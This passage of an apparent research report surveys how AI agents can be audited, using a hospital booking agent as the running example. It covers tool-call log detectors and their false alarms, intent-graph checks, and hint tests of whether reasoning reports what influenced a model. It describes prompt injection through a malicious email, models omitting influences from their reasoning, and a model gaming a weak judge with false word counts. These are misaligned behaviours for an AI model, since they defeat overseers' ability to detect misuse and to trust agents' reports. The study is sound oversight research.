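Zavrak's figures also depend on the benchmark. On ATBench, which has shorter sessions and subtler attacks, the same kind of tree ensemble detected 64.3% of attacks and wrongly flagged 27.4% of normal sessions. In RAS-Eval, all the attacks targeted one model, GLM-4-Flash, while the normal sessions came from eight models. Zavrak acknowledges that the detector may have partly learned to recognise GLM-4-Flash's writing.

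Zavrak compares this work with several earlier detectors. MindGuard reports an average precision of 94% to 99% on poisoned tools, but it needs the model's attention weights, which a customer of a closed model cannot obtain. TrajAD and SentinelAgent both call a language model at detection time. Trajectory Guard is a lightweight model that checks an agent's sequence of actions for anomalies in real time. *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (2025) concerns unnoticed faults rather than attacks, and used two labelled sets of 4,275 and 894 items. Zavrak cites detection rates of up to 98% for it.

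The comparison also includes a detector with a false-alarm rate of 66.7%. In *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, Del Rosario (2025) trained a security language model with eight billion parameters on 80,851 examples. Zavrak's table lists it as a tree-based classifier, but Del Rosario describes a language model throughout. The model answered 74.3% of multiple-choice security questions correctly. Del Rosario then tested it on 30 hand-labelled traces, half of them malicious. It labelled nine of the malicious traces correctly and the other six as suspicious. It labelled ten of the 15 normal traces as malicious, five as suspicious and none as benign.

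The 66.7% figure is based on 15 traces, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 40% to 85%. The training data still seems to be the clear cause. Del Rosario estimates that 90% of it concerned attacks, so the model had seen few ordinary sequences of steps. Lengthening the prompt with two worked examples and a reminder that most business workflows are benign changed none of the error rates.

Most of the attacks in these tests were synthetic. Liu and colleagues designed theirs to break either the order of calls or the match between the calls' contents, the two things their detector checks. RAS-Eval's developers chose the manipulations it uses as attacks, and Del Rosario had a language model write 35,026 training traces from templates. The closest to field evidence is a red-team exercise in which a technology company's staff attacked one of its production systems. Liu and colleagues report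 that their detector flagged 132 of the 140 runs whose paths the testers had altered, but the testers had designed those anomalies too. A detection rate from such tests applies only to the kinds of attack the researchers imagined. The false-alarm rate may be too low, since generated normal runs are probably more uniform than a real clinic's work.

### Why most alerts are false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alerts if misuse is rare. Suppose an organisation has 100,000 agent runs a day, of which 10 are bad, and a detector that catches 95% of bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of good ones:

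```
true alerts      10 × 0.95          =      9.5
false alerts     99,990 × 0.01      ≈  1,000
share true       9.5 / 1,009.4      ≈      0.9%
```

Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The odds that a run is bad start at 1 to 9,999. An alert is 95 times as likely for a bad run as for a good one, so it raises the odds to about 1 to 105. At five minutes per alert, analysts would need 84 hours to review a day's alerts. For half of the alerts to be true, the detector could wrongly flag only about one good run in 10,500.

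The published error rates all exceed 1%. The table applies them to the same 100,000 runs, on the generous assumption that they hold outside the benchmark.

| Detector and test | Bad runs detected | Good runs flagged | False alerts per true alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invented example | 95% | 1% | 105 |
| Liu and colleagues, clinic, DeepSeek-V3 | 96.3% | 3.3% (derived) | about 350 |
| Zavrak, decision trees, RAS-Eval | 92.7% | 7.1% | about 770 |
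| Zavrak, decision trees, ATBench | 64.3% | 27.4% | about 4,300 |
| Del Rosario, 30 traces | 60% | 66.7% | about 11,000 |

Benchmarks contain too many attacks to show what share of a detector's alerts would be true in a workplace (its precision). In RAS-Eval, 86% of sessions are attacked, so most alerts would be true with almost any detector.

A second check can help considerably. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about nine true alerts and ten false ones would remain after both checks. But two detectors that use the same log are unlikely to be independent, since both will probably flag an odd but legitimate run. The second check would work better if it used other evidence, such as the clinic's list of patients due a follow-up.

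### Comparing calls with the declared task

Some detectors compare a run with what the user asked for instead of with past runs. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, Shavit (2026) has a language model write a plan for each task before the agent reads anything. The planning model receives only the system's instructions, the user's request and the list of available tools, so text in a malicious email can't influence the plan. The plan is an intent graph, in which each node is a goal with the tools allowed for it and any limits on their parameters. An arrow between two nodes means the agent has to reach one goal before starting on the other.

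Ordinary program code then checks every call against the graph, with a median time of 5.7 microseconds:

1. The code finds the goals whose preconditions are met. If none of them allows the tool, it blocks the call, either as outside the plan or as out of order.
2. It tests the call's parameters against the limits for those goals. If the request names one recipient and the agent writes to another, the code flags the call.
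3. It simulates which later goals the call would unlock and blocks the call if one of them looks like a serious escalation of privileges.
4. It looks for text from an earlier failed call. If the parameters of a new call repeat that text within 30 seconds, it flags the new call too.

Shavit, of the security company Silverfort, applied this audit to logged runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel, chat and banking tasks in which some of the content contains injected instructions. The agent was a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. On 76 tasks set aside for testing, attacks succeeded in 45.7% of the attacked runs. If the audit had stopped every call it flagged, the figure would have been 3.3%. The audit also flagged 40.4% of the normal tasks.

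Across all attacked runs, the first check blocked 80.6% of malicious calls. The parameter limits flagged another 7.1%, the check for repeated text flagged 1.7%, and 10.6% got through. The third check never fired on a malicious call. Shavit had set its threshold so high that it blocks only administrative escalations. The test therefore gives no evidence that the third check works, and an auditor should not count it as a safeguard.

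Many of the false alarms came from harmless lookups. Shavit sorted the benchmark's 69 tools by hand and exempted 44 that only read the user's own data, reasoning that an injected read does no harm until the agent writes or sends something. In the table, an attack counts as successful if the audit would have missed its first harmful step.

| Checks in use | Attacks that succeed | Normal tasks flagged |
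|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | none |
| List of allowed tools | 9.6% | 16.2% |
| Allowed tools and parameter limits | 4.3% | 32.9% |
| The same, with reads exempt | 4.3% | 25.4% |
| All four checks | 2.0% | 40.4% |

A reasoning model can then review the flagged calls. It is given the request, the plan and the earlier calls, but not the tools' outputs. In one set of runs with reads exempt and no ordering rules, it cleared 7 of the 28 flagged calls that were normal and none of the 226 that were harmful. This reduced the share of normal tasks flagged from 27.6% to 21.1%. At 100,000 runs a day, about 21,000 would still be flagged.

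The exemption for reads would be a mistake at the hospital, because reading patient 4471's diagnoses is already the breach, yet the audit would pass it since opening the record only reads data. Removing the exemption would not help much, because any sensible plan for booking follow-ups includes opening records. The planner also can't list the right patients, since it has only the request and leaves open any value the agent will look up later. In the test, 61% of goals had no limits on parameters. Run B therefore passes all four checks until the agent tries to send the diagnoses somewhere.

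Shavit's comparison with simpler defences is also less favourable to the intent graph. In AgentDojo's own published runs, only 6.5% of attacks succeeded when a language model chose the relevant tools beforehand, and this filter did not reduce the number of normal tasks completed. The figures for the intent graph come from replayed logs, on the assumption that a blocked agent does not try another route. Shavit also ran a live test with a newer model, GPT-5.2, but it followed none of the 20 injected instructions, so the audit had no successful attacks to stop. Agents that resist injection benefit the hospital, but they also make bad runs rarer, so a larger share of alerts are false.

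### Auditing selected calls with the reasoning included

*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) uses written rules to decide which calls a language model should examine. A rule can match a single pending call, such as a certain type of shell command, or a sequence, such as sensitive data entering the run and a later call that sends data out. When a rule matches, the model receives the task, the rule and the agent's most recent records, including its stated reasoning. It then labels the call benign, suspicious or malicious. One malicious verdict or three suspicious ones flag the run.

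Another language model improves the rules and the auditor's instructions over several rounds. It sees examples of missed and wrongly flagged runs, and the system keeps a revision only if it raises

```
J = TPR − FPR − λ · C / C₀
```

where TPR is the share of harmful runs that the system flags, FPR is the share of safe runs that it flags, C is the cost in tokens (the units of text a model processes) and C₀ is the cost before tuning. The weight λ, here 0.1, sets how much detection the system may give up to save money.

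The test used 149 recorded runs from OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of workplace tasks, of which 81 ended in harm.

| Configuration | Harmful runs flagged | Safe runs flagged | Model audits per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model audits every call | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 |
| Rules before tuning | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 |
| Rules after tuning | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 |

Tuning made the audit cheaper and halved the false alarms compared with auditing everything, but it also caused the audit to miss some harm. The detection rate needs correcting because Zhang and colleagues counted a trace as detected whenever the auditing model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, refused to process its harmful content. These refusals make up 14 of the tuned system's 59 detections. Without them, the rate is at least 55.6%. It could be higher because the audit stopped at each refusal, and later calls might have led to a flag.

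The study does not measure what the stated reasoning adds, because the auditing model had access to it in all three configurations. The same limitation applies to the tests on two simulated multi-agent systems. In each system, both the full audit and the selective one caught all ten attacks and flagged none of the ten normal runs, but the reasoning of every agent inside the system was again on record. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a compromised agent may record misleading reasoning.

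The benchmark's labels record whether a run caused harm, through either a malicious request or carelessness. A correct detection therefore shows that the agent did something unsafe, but the agent may have done it while pursuing exactly the task it was given.

### How hospitals explained access to records

Hospitals had to infer from logs why staff opened patient records long before they had AI agents. In *Explanation-Based Auditing*, Fabbri and LeFevre (2011) studied the records system of the University of Michigan's hospitals, which logged over four million accesses in a single week. Each entry gave the time, the employee, the patient and the action, but not the reason. The reason could not be inferred from the access rules either, because hospitals let far more people open a record than have cause to. Stricter rules might stop a doctor from opening a patient's record in an emergency, and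 they would have to keep up with medical students, who could change departments every week.

Fabbri and LeFevre observed that the reason for an access is often recorded elsewhere in the hospital's database. If a patient had an appointment with Dr Dave, the appointment explains why he opened her record. They define an explanation template as a database query that connects the patient in a log entry, through other tables, to the employee in the same entry. An appointment with another doctor explains Dr Dave's access only if a further link, such as a shared department, connects that doctor to him. An algorithm proposes templates that explain many accesses, and an administrator reviews them.

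For the booking agent, a template could be:

```
SELECT L.time, L.patient
FROM   Log L, Followups F
WHERE  L.patient     = F.patient
AND    F.assigned_to = L.agent
AND    F.due_date BETWEEN L.date AND L.date + 7
```

The template explains an access if the clinic had assigned the agent a follow-up for that patient within the coming week. It must link the access to a particular follow-up, because a template that only connected the agent to the clinic would explain every access to every patient there.

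With common templates and some inferred working relationships, Fabbri and LeFevre could explain over 94% of accesses. Their follow-up study, *Explaining accesses to electronic medical records using diagnosis information* (2012), adds patients' diagnoses to the evidence. The compliance officer then has to review only the unexplained accesses. This is far less work, but the first study's data covered 4.5 million accesses, so the remaining 6% could be about 270,000.

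The method suits the clinic because it adds evidence from outside the log. If patient 4471 had no follow-up due, run B's access would have no explanation, and the auditor would have a specific reason to examine it. If she did have one due, the template would explain run B's access just as it explains run A's. That would show that a legitimate reason existed, but not that the agent acted on it. Some templates provide even weaker evidence, such as Fabbri and LeFevre's example that explains an access by the same employee's earlier access to the record. Under that template, a first improper access could serve as the explanation for all the later ones.

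### Where log detectors fail

Misuse can look normal even when the log is complete. Zavrak's detector caught 87% of attacks that altered both the inputs and outputs of tools, but only 37% of the 57 attacks in one test that altered inputs alone. Replacing one file path or document number with another of the same kind barely changes the features the detector uses. A missing step can be equally hard to notice. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) notes that an omission hardly changes the shape of a run. It cites a study of agents that falsely reported success, in which no combination of five judging models and five prompts exceeded an AUROC of 0.65. If the agent in run B collects the diagnoses and books nothing, the only sign may be a missing calendar entry. The hospital could write a rule to flag missing bookings, but it would not catch an agent that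 collects the diagnoses and also makes the booking.

Legitimate work can look like an attack. Del Rosario's model classified ten normal traces as malicious. In one, an agent queried a database, made a PDF and emailed the report, which the model labelled as data exfiltration. It also labelled routine checks of disk space as an attempt to exhaust resources. Comparing calls with the declared task only partly avoids this, because the plan may be wrong. In Shavit's test, at least 15% of the normal tasks needed a tool that the plan left out. On the development tasks, 26 of the 35 flags on normal calls arose because the agent took permitted steps in an unexpected order.

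A baseline can also go out of date. If the hospital updates the model or edits the prompt, the agent may start to check the calendar before opening records, and the system would then treat every booking as an anomaly until it learned the new pattern. None of these studies tested such a change. The closest evidence comes from Zavrak, who divided the data in two ways. Metadata alone gave an AUROC of 0.898 when the training and test sessions shared tasks, but only 0.640 when the test used new tasks, because the detector had largely learned which tools went with which task. Even a measured false-alarm rate may not stay constant. In Zhang and colleagues' study, one fixed configuration flagged 4 of 68 safe runs in the final test but 8 of 33 in an earlier set.

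When Liu and colleagues' detector relearns normal behaviour, it can add patterns from new runs but, by design, never removes old ones. If the hospital withdrew the agent's authority to look up diagnoses, the detector would still count sequences from before the change as normal. An auditor should therefore ask which version of the agent produced the baseline, and whether the agent's purpose has changed since.

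Finally, harm can build up over many ordinary calls. An agent might open 40 records in a week, each alongside a genuine booking, and so collect the diagnoses of 40 patients. A detector that scores each session separately would score all 40 as normal. Shavit tested a similar case by joining benchmark tasks into long sessions for 12 invented users, then gradually replacing one user's typical requests with another's. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the intent graph caught 5% of the changed events, which is no better than chance, because each new request defined a new task and the calls fitted that task. A statistical profile of the user caught only 13% to 15%.

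Adding up weak signals sometimes helps. In Zhang and colleagues' final test, flagging a run after three suspicious verdicts added eight detections and one false alarm, but in the earlier set it added two detections and five false alarms. For the hospital, a weekly count of records opened per booking might be more useful, but it would reveal nothing if every record had a matching booking.

### What logs do well

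Checking logs in full takes little time or compute. Shavit's code needs microseconds per call, so an organisation can apply it to all 100,000 runs and keep slower methods for the few that matter. In Zhang and colleagues' test, choosing calls by rule reduced tokens per run by 69%. Most other evidence about an agent's purpose needs a language model or a person to interpret it, and nobody could collect it for every run with so little time and compute.

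A log also does not depend on the agent's account of itself. If the gateway writes the entries and the agent cannot access them, the agent can't hide that it opened a record by giving a plausible reason for something else. This holds only as long as the entries are genuine and nobody can alter them afterwards. A hospital that uses a closed model can keep such a log at its own gateway without asking the developer for anything, but it needs to keep the contents of the calls. If privacy rules allow only metadata, the hospital can only use a detector of the kind that scored 0.640 in Zavrak's test.

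The log is usually enough to establish a plain breach of permission. If the booking agent opens a sealed psychiatric file, the log entry and the access policy show the violation, and the auditor doesn't need to know whether the agent wanted an appointment date or a diagnosis. The base-rate problem doesn't arise either, because the auditor is checking a definite rule against a recorded fact. The same applies when the agent emails patient data outside the hospital and the policy forbids it. Run B becomes visible in the hospital's log when the agent sends that email, one step after it has read the diagnoses.

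## Experiments on whether models state what influenced them

Unlike a tool-call log, a transcript includes the agent's stated reasoning. If the booking agent wrote that it needed a follow-up date and then opened record 4471, an auditor might accept that as the purpose of the call. This would be safe only if the stated reason is what led to the call. Researchers test whether such statements are reliable by planting a known influence and checking whether the model mentions it.

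### What faithfulness means

Stated reasoning is faithful to the degree that it reports what produced the answer or action. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, use a similar definition from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in which faithfulness is the alignment between an explanation and the model's true reasoning process. Reasoning can be unfaithful because it cites a factor that had no influence or omits one that did.

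Faithfulness is easy to confuse with plausibility, correctness, and agreement between reasoning and action. Suppose that in run B, where a malicious email led the agent to open the record, the agent wrote, "Patient 4471 has a follow-up due, so I need the date from her record." A reader would find this plausible. It may also be correct, since she may well have a follow-up due and the record does contain the date. It agrees with the action, because the next call opens that record. But it is unfaithful because it omits the email that led to the call. If the agent had instead written that an email told it to collect diagnoses, its reasoning would have been faithful, although the agent was mistaken about who may give it instructions.

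This is Davidson's distinction between a reason someone has and the reason they acted on, applied to text. Some studies use "faithful" for other properties, so an auditor reading a faithfulness score needs to check what the researchers measured.

### How the hint test works

The usual experiment is called a hint test:

1. The experimenter asks the model a multiple-choice question and records the answer.
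2. The experimenter asks again, with a cue towards a different option, such as a sentence claiming that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. The experimenter keeps only the cases in which the answer switches to the cued option.
4. A judge, usually another language model, reads the reasoning in those cases and decides whether it mentions the cue.

The result is a simple proportion:

```
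mention rate  =  switched answers whose reasoning mentions the cue
                 -------------------------------------------------
                              all switched answers
```

Suppose an experimenter asks 500 questions. With the cue added, 380 answers stay the same, 10 switch to an option the cue did not suggest, and 110 switch to the cued option. If the reasoning mentions the cue in 44 of those 110 cases, the mention rate is 40%. The calculation excludes the other 390 cases.

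Some of the 110 switches may be due to chance. If the model changes its answer 6% of the time when asked twice without a cue, and spreads these changes evenly over the other three options, about 10 of the 500 answers would switch to the cued option by chance. Reasoning that didn't credit the cue would be accurate in those 10 cases, so the corrected rate could be 44 out of 100. The correction matters more when a cue has little effect. If only 20 answers had switched, half of those switches could be due to chance.

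The test also measures only omissions. A model might mention a cue that made no difference, but the experimenter has discarded those cases.

The method comes from *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), by Turpin, Michael and colleagues, who added biasing features to prompts, such as a suggested answer or a pattern in where the right answers appeared. These features changed the models' answers, but the models' written explanations did not mention them. Those models wrote out their reasoning because the prompt asked for it. Chen and colleagues (2025), of the AI company Anthropic, ran the first large test on models trained to reason at length before answering. Young (2026) reports their main results in *Lie to Me*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to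 be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so an auditor should not take length as a sign of candour. When reinforcement learning led a model to use hints more often, the model mentioned them in fewer than 2% of cases.

### Results from 2026

*Lie to Me* extends the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and run. Young took 498 questions from MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). He used the same six kinds of cue as Chen and colleagues, each pointing to a wrong answer. This took 41,832 runs. The five written cues led the models to switch answers 10,276 times. The sixth cue only reordered the options, so Young left it out of the main analysis.

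Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found that the reasoning acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of the switched cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of this variation. Two 32-billion-parameter models, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%.

DeepSeek-R1's mention rate was 39% in the first study and 74.8% in the second. Young suggests that the later cues were more explicit, that the judge applied a broader criterion, and that the developer may have updated the model in between. An auditor can't treat a published mention rate as a fixed property of a model, because it also depends on the cue and the judge.

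The kind of cue made a large difference. The last two columns of the table come from two ways of judging the same answers.

| What the cue claims | Switched answers | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Keywords, then a panel of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
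| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Somebody obtained this answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

According to Claude Sonnet 4, the models acknowledged cues that suggested cheating more often than cues that applied social pressure. Young also cites Cornish and Rogers, who tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The lower rates may be the relevant ones for the hospital, because a malicious email is likely to look like an ordinary request.

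*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) searched the same models' thinking and final answers separately for words related to the cue. In 55.4% of 10,506 cases, the words appeared only in the thinking. They appeared in both texts in 32.4% of cases, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. GPT-OSS-120B followed the cue 819 times without using any of these words in its answers, though they appeared in 93.0% of its thinking texts. If the hospital kept only the messages its agent sends to the clinic desk, it would probably miss many of the influences mentioned in the full reasoning.

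The 11.8% figure probably underestimates how often models say nothing about a cue, because the keywords include "consistent", "pattern" and "source", which can easily appear in a long text for other reasons. The gap between thinking and answer doesn't show that a model hid anything, since a short answer may leave out most of the reasoning. Young suspects that the gap comes from training rather than deception.

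Fewer outsiders can run hint tests on closed models, because some developers show customers only a summary of the reasoning. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) tested four models from late 2025 on 100 school mathematics problems, using a different measure that counts reasoning as faithful if the model gives a different answer when told to reply with only a number. GPT-5.2 scored 54% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 27%. A model that can solve an easy problem without writing anything down gets a low score, however accurately it describes its steps. Claude's score rose to 89.1% when Mehta sampled five solutions per problem instead of one. Because each solution is generated in the same way, the average should hardly have changed, so the jump probably reflects a fault in the measurement.

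### Whether silence makes the reasoning unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava object that hint tests count incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. A model's computation involves a very large number of operations, so any short description of it has to leave things out. Reasoning that omits the hint may still accurately describe how the model compared the options.

Researchers ran hint tests, in which a cue suggests an answer, on three models with three to eight billion parameters. When models switched to the suggested answer, their reasoning did not mention the cue in at least 80% of cases. The researchers then tested these cases in other ways, by removing the reasoning or making the model unlearn one of its steps. For some models, more than half of the supposedly unfaithful texts contained reasoning that affected the answer. The researchers also found that reasoning can carry part of a cue's influence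 without mentioning it, for example by giving arguments for the suggested option.

They also sampled each question 128 times and estimated the chance that at least one of k samples would mention the cue:

```
faithful@k  =  average over questions of  [ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) ]
```

Here n is the number of samples whose answer switched, c is how many of those mention the cue, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With the professor cue, the figure for gemma-3-4b-it was close to 0.9 at k = 16, while the other two models stayed below 0.5. More samples made little difference with cues hidden in metadata or visual marks. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the models' failure to mention the professor is incompleteness, since they could mention the professor and sometimes did.

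This is of limited help to an auditor, who usually has only one transcript of the disputed run. If each sample had only a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, there would be about an 89% chance that at least one of 16 samples mentioned him (1 − 0.87¹⁶), but 87% of single transcripts would not. In run B, the omitted item is the email, the fact the hospital most needs. A complete and accurate account of the agent's other steps would not make up for that omission.

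The objection does affect how an auditor should treat the rest of the text. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, argued that reasoning can be informative even if it fails such tests. An agent that omits the email may still report correctly which records it opened and what it found there. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) makes a related point about explanations a model gives afterwards. If an explanation leaves out a known influence, the model may not have used that influence while writing the explanation, or it may have used it without naming it. An auditor can't tell which happened by reading more transcripts.

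To treat silence about the email as evidence, an auditor needs to know how likely the reasoning is to omit the email when the email led to the call, and how likely it is to do so when the email had no effect. Young's overall result suggests about 30% for the first, if it carries over to agents. Young did not measure the second, because the test discards those cases. If an agent almost never mentions emails it ignores, silence would lower the odds that the email mattered to about a third of what they were.

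### How the judge affects the result

The two classifiers in Young's first study disagree by more than their overall rates suggest. The combined method found acknowledgements with 82.6% of the switched answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 found them with 69.7%. The professor cue had the second-lowest acknowledgement rate under one method and the highest under the other. Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh of the 12 models with Claude as the judge, at 68.3%, but first with the combined method, at 98.9%.

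The methods applied different standards. The combined method first searched for telltale phrases and counted any match as an acknowledgement. The panel of three language models judged only the remaining cases. Claude judged in every case whether the reasoning depended on the cue. If a model wrote that a professor favours C but that it would work out the answer itself, and then chose C, the phrase search would count this as an acknowledgement. Claude might well not count it, because the model wrote that it would not rely on the professor.

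Young measured agreement between classifiers with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was as low as 0.06 for the professor cue. Young had no human labels to show which classifier was more accurate. Zaman and Srivastava compared their judge with their own labels and found 80% agreement.

For an audit, it is best to record mention (the agent's reasoning refers to the email) separately from reliance (the reasoning presents the email as the agent's reason for opening the record). Two readers can easily check mention, while reliance requires more judgement but is closer to what the hospital wants to know.

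### How far quiz results apply to agents

In a hint test, the cue suggests an answer to a question the model was already trying to answer, whereas a malicious email gives the agent a different task. The agent also works over many steps and may mention the email at one step but not the next, so the rate at which models mention the cue per question does not convert into a rate per run.

Influences on real work can also be hard to recognise. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected behaviour in models' responses to realistic prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers a piece of code would produce. When the researchers renamed the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in one of 30. Another model invented a file name for a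 tool call because its instructions included a rule against adding any text besides the call. Without the rule, it pointed out that the file was missing. An auditor who searched these transcripts for suspicious cues would probably have overlooked the parameter names and the formatting rule.

Results from planted cues may not generalise either. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method by Hase and Potts for training models to give more faithful reasoning. The method gained 35 percentage points in hint tests but only 2 points on a broader set of benchmark questions. Hint tests show that a model can act on an influence and leave it out of its reasoning, but how often this happens in the tests is a poor guide to how often a booking agent would do it.

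### Whether reasoning agrees with the next call

Some studies of agents compare the stated reasoning with what the agent does next. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, examined agents that answer questions by searching for information. They count a search as faithful if it follows from a knowledge gap that the preceding reasoning identifies or implies. A separate score measures whether the reasoning after a search properly uses the results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged both.

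The table gives the results for several agents on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into a search engine.

| Agent | Searches that follow from the reasoning | Reasoning that uses the results |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 93.5% | 68.5% |
| Search-R1, variant trained with a format reward | 90.6% | 24.1% |
| ReSearch, base version | 86.9% | 70.7% |
| DeSA, 7 billion parameters | 62.7% | 25.5% |

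On HotpotQA, where the agent has to combine several facts, 81.7% of Search-R1's searches followed from its reasoning. As in the hint tests, the result depends on the judge. For one version of ReSearch, Claude accepted 80.8% of the searches, but a model that tests for strict logical implication accepted only 58.3%.

An auditor could apply the same check to the booking agent. If the agent writes that it will look at the calendar and then opens a patient's record, the auditor has good reason to look more closely. The mismatch doesn't prove that the agent had another purpose, since 37% of DeSA's searches failed the check in what appears to be ordinary work.

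A high agreement score does not show that the reasoning caused the call. A model bases a tool call on everything in its context, including the user's instruction, the email and its own reasoning. The email could lead the agent both to write a sentence about appointment dates and to open the record, so the two would agree because they have a common cause. In run A, the booking would produce the same sentence and the same call, so agreement may be no better than a matching log at separating the two purposes. To learn which part of the context mattered, an investigator has to change part of it and run the agent again.

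Training can weaken this evidence further. Zhou and colleagues trained an agent by rewarding reasoning that a judge considered faithful. Its scores improved by about 14% for using search results and about 7.7% for giving answers that follow from its reasoning. These scores would rise whether the agent had learned to reason more carefully or to write text that fits its actions better.

Another use of the word "faithful" appears in Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Before You Commit*. For them, a step of reasoning is faithful if the available evidence supports it. A run's unfaithfulness is the share of steps without enough support:

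```
U  =  (1 / L) · Σ 1[ Γ(step | task, earlier steps, evidence) < ε ]      (sum over all L steps)
```

Γ is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the evidence supports a step, and ε is the minimum acceptable score. The bracket equals 1 if a step scores below ε and 0 otherwise. Their system looks for faults such as missing assumptions, circular arguments and contradictions, and repairs them before the agent acts.

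They argue that this matters more for agents than for question answering, because an agent stores its conclusions and uses them in later steps. This is also a reason to expect an agent's reasoning to have some effect on what it does. But the measure checks whether a step was justified. In run B, the clinic's list may fully support "patient 4471 has a follow-up due", and the email fully supports "this email asks for the diagnoses". Both statements would pass, although only one gives the cause of the call.

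### Asking a model why it acted

*What Would Falsify It?* explains why an agent's own account of its reasons, though the easiest evidence to get after an incident, has limited value. The model produces the account in a new computation that starts from the transcript, including the answer it has already given. This computation may not use the information that drove the original decision. The model could construct a plausible account from the transcript alone, as an outsider could.

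*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) examined how six frontier models explained their errors. At the end of 603 sessions, the researchers told the model which text the teenager had written and asked it to explain its reasoning. The model blamed the text or the set-up for its error in only four sessions. DeepSeek V4 was especially self-critical, using "stereotype" or a related word in 68 of its 114 explanations. It began 108 of them by thanking the user. The paper concludes that these explanations are better understood as a genre of plausible text than as a readout of the process behind the judgement. The uniform style fits that conclusion, but the study analysed wording and did not test what had caused the errors.

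Karvonen and colleagues tested this more directly. They sampled each question ten times with a cue and ten times without it. The cue was either a user's opinion about a personal dispute or a hint in an exam question. They compared the answers to identify cases where the cue clearly changed the answer and cases where it made little difference. They then showed the model one of its own answers and asked why it had given that answer. Each test had 150 cases of each kind, so it also measured how often a model credits a cue that made little difference.

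| Model | Opinion credited: mattered / did not matter | Exam hint credited: mattered / did not matter |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1% / 1% | 9% / 1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to explain itself | 84% / 82% | 59% / 58% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0% / 0% | 38% / 3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, trained to explain itself | 61% / 31% | 70% / 29% |

The training used explanations that earlier prompt-editing experiments had supported. After training, the small model usually said the cue had influenced it, whether or not it had, so its explanations contained more admissions but were no more informative. The large model learned to some extent to distinguish cases where the cue had mattered from cases where it had not.

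Before training, the large model credited an exam hint about 13 times as often when the hint mattered as when it did not (38% against 3%). By Bayes' rule, an admission was therefore strong evidence that the hint mattered, though admissions were rare. After training, the ratio was only 2.4. Silence became more informative because it reduced the odds that the hint mattered to about 42% of their previous value, compared with 64% before training. An auditor who knew only that a model "admits influence 70% of the time" could not calculate either the ratio or the effect of silence.

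Claude Opus 4.8, an outside model given the same transcripts and question, was right in 64% of the large model's cases, compared with 68% for the large model itself after training. Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether a model has privileged access to its own workings. They trained two small models to predict how edits to a prompt would change behaviour, each on data about itself and on the same amount of data about the other. With privileged access, a model should have predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, but neither had an advantage. Li and colleagues (2026) did find an advantage with the same two models in a narrower hint test, so the question is still open. Until it is settled, the hospital should not give the agent's own account more weight than another model's reading of the same transcript.

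### Training models to confess

OpenAI has tried to make the accounts models give after answering more reliable by training for honesty separately from the task. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a confession as a second output that the model writes after its answer. In it, the model lists the instructions and constraints the answer should have satisfied, assesses whether the answer satisfied each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores only the confession, so admitting a fault cannot reduce the reward for the answer, even if the model earned that reward by cheating.

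Barak, Wu and colleagues explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (2026) why they expect this to favour honesty. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance. Training will then favour the trick. In the confession, a false denial might also fool the judge half the time. But the model can easily point to the trick, and the judge can easily check it, so an honest admission should succeed more than half the time.

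OpenAI tested the idea by training a model with a weak judge that was bad at counting words. The model learned to fool the judge by labelling sentences in its answers with false word counts. Its confessions became more accurate during the same training, even though the judge grading them was equally weak, and it eventually admitted nearly all of its failures.

The main experiment used a version of GPT-5 Thinking and tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. OpenAI reports that the probability of a false negative, where the model breaks an instruction and does not confess, averaged 4.4%. As defined, this is a share of all runs. The share of failures that go unreported depends on how often the model fails:

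```
unreported share of failures  =  4.4% / share of runs with a failure

failures in 50% of runs:   4.4 / 50  ≈   9%
failures in 20% of runs:   4.4 / 20  =  22%
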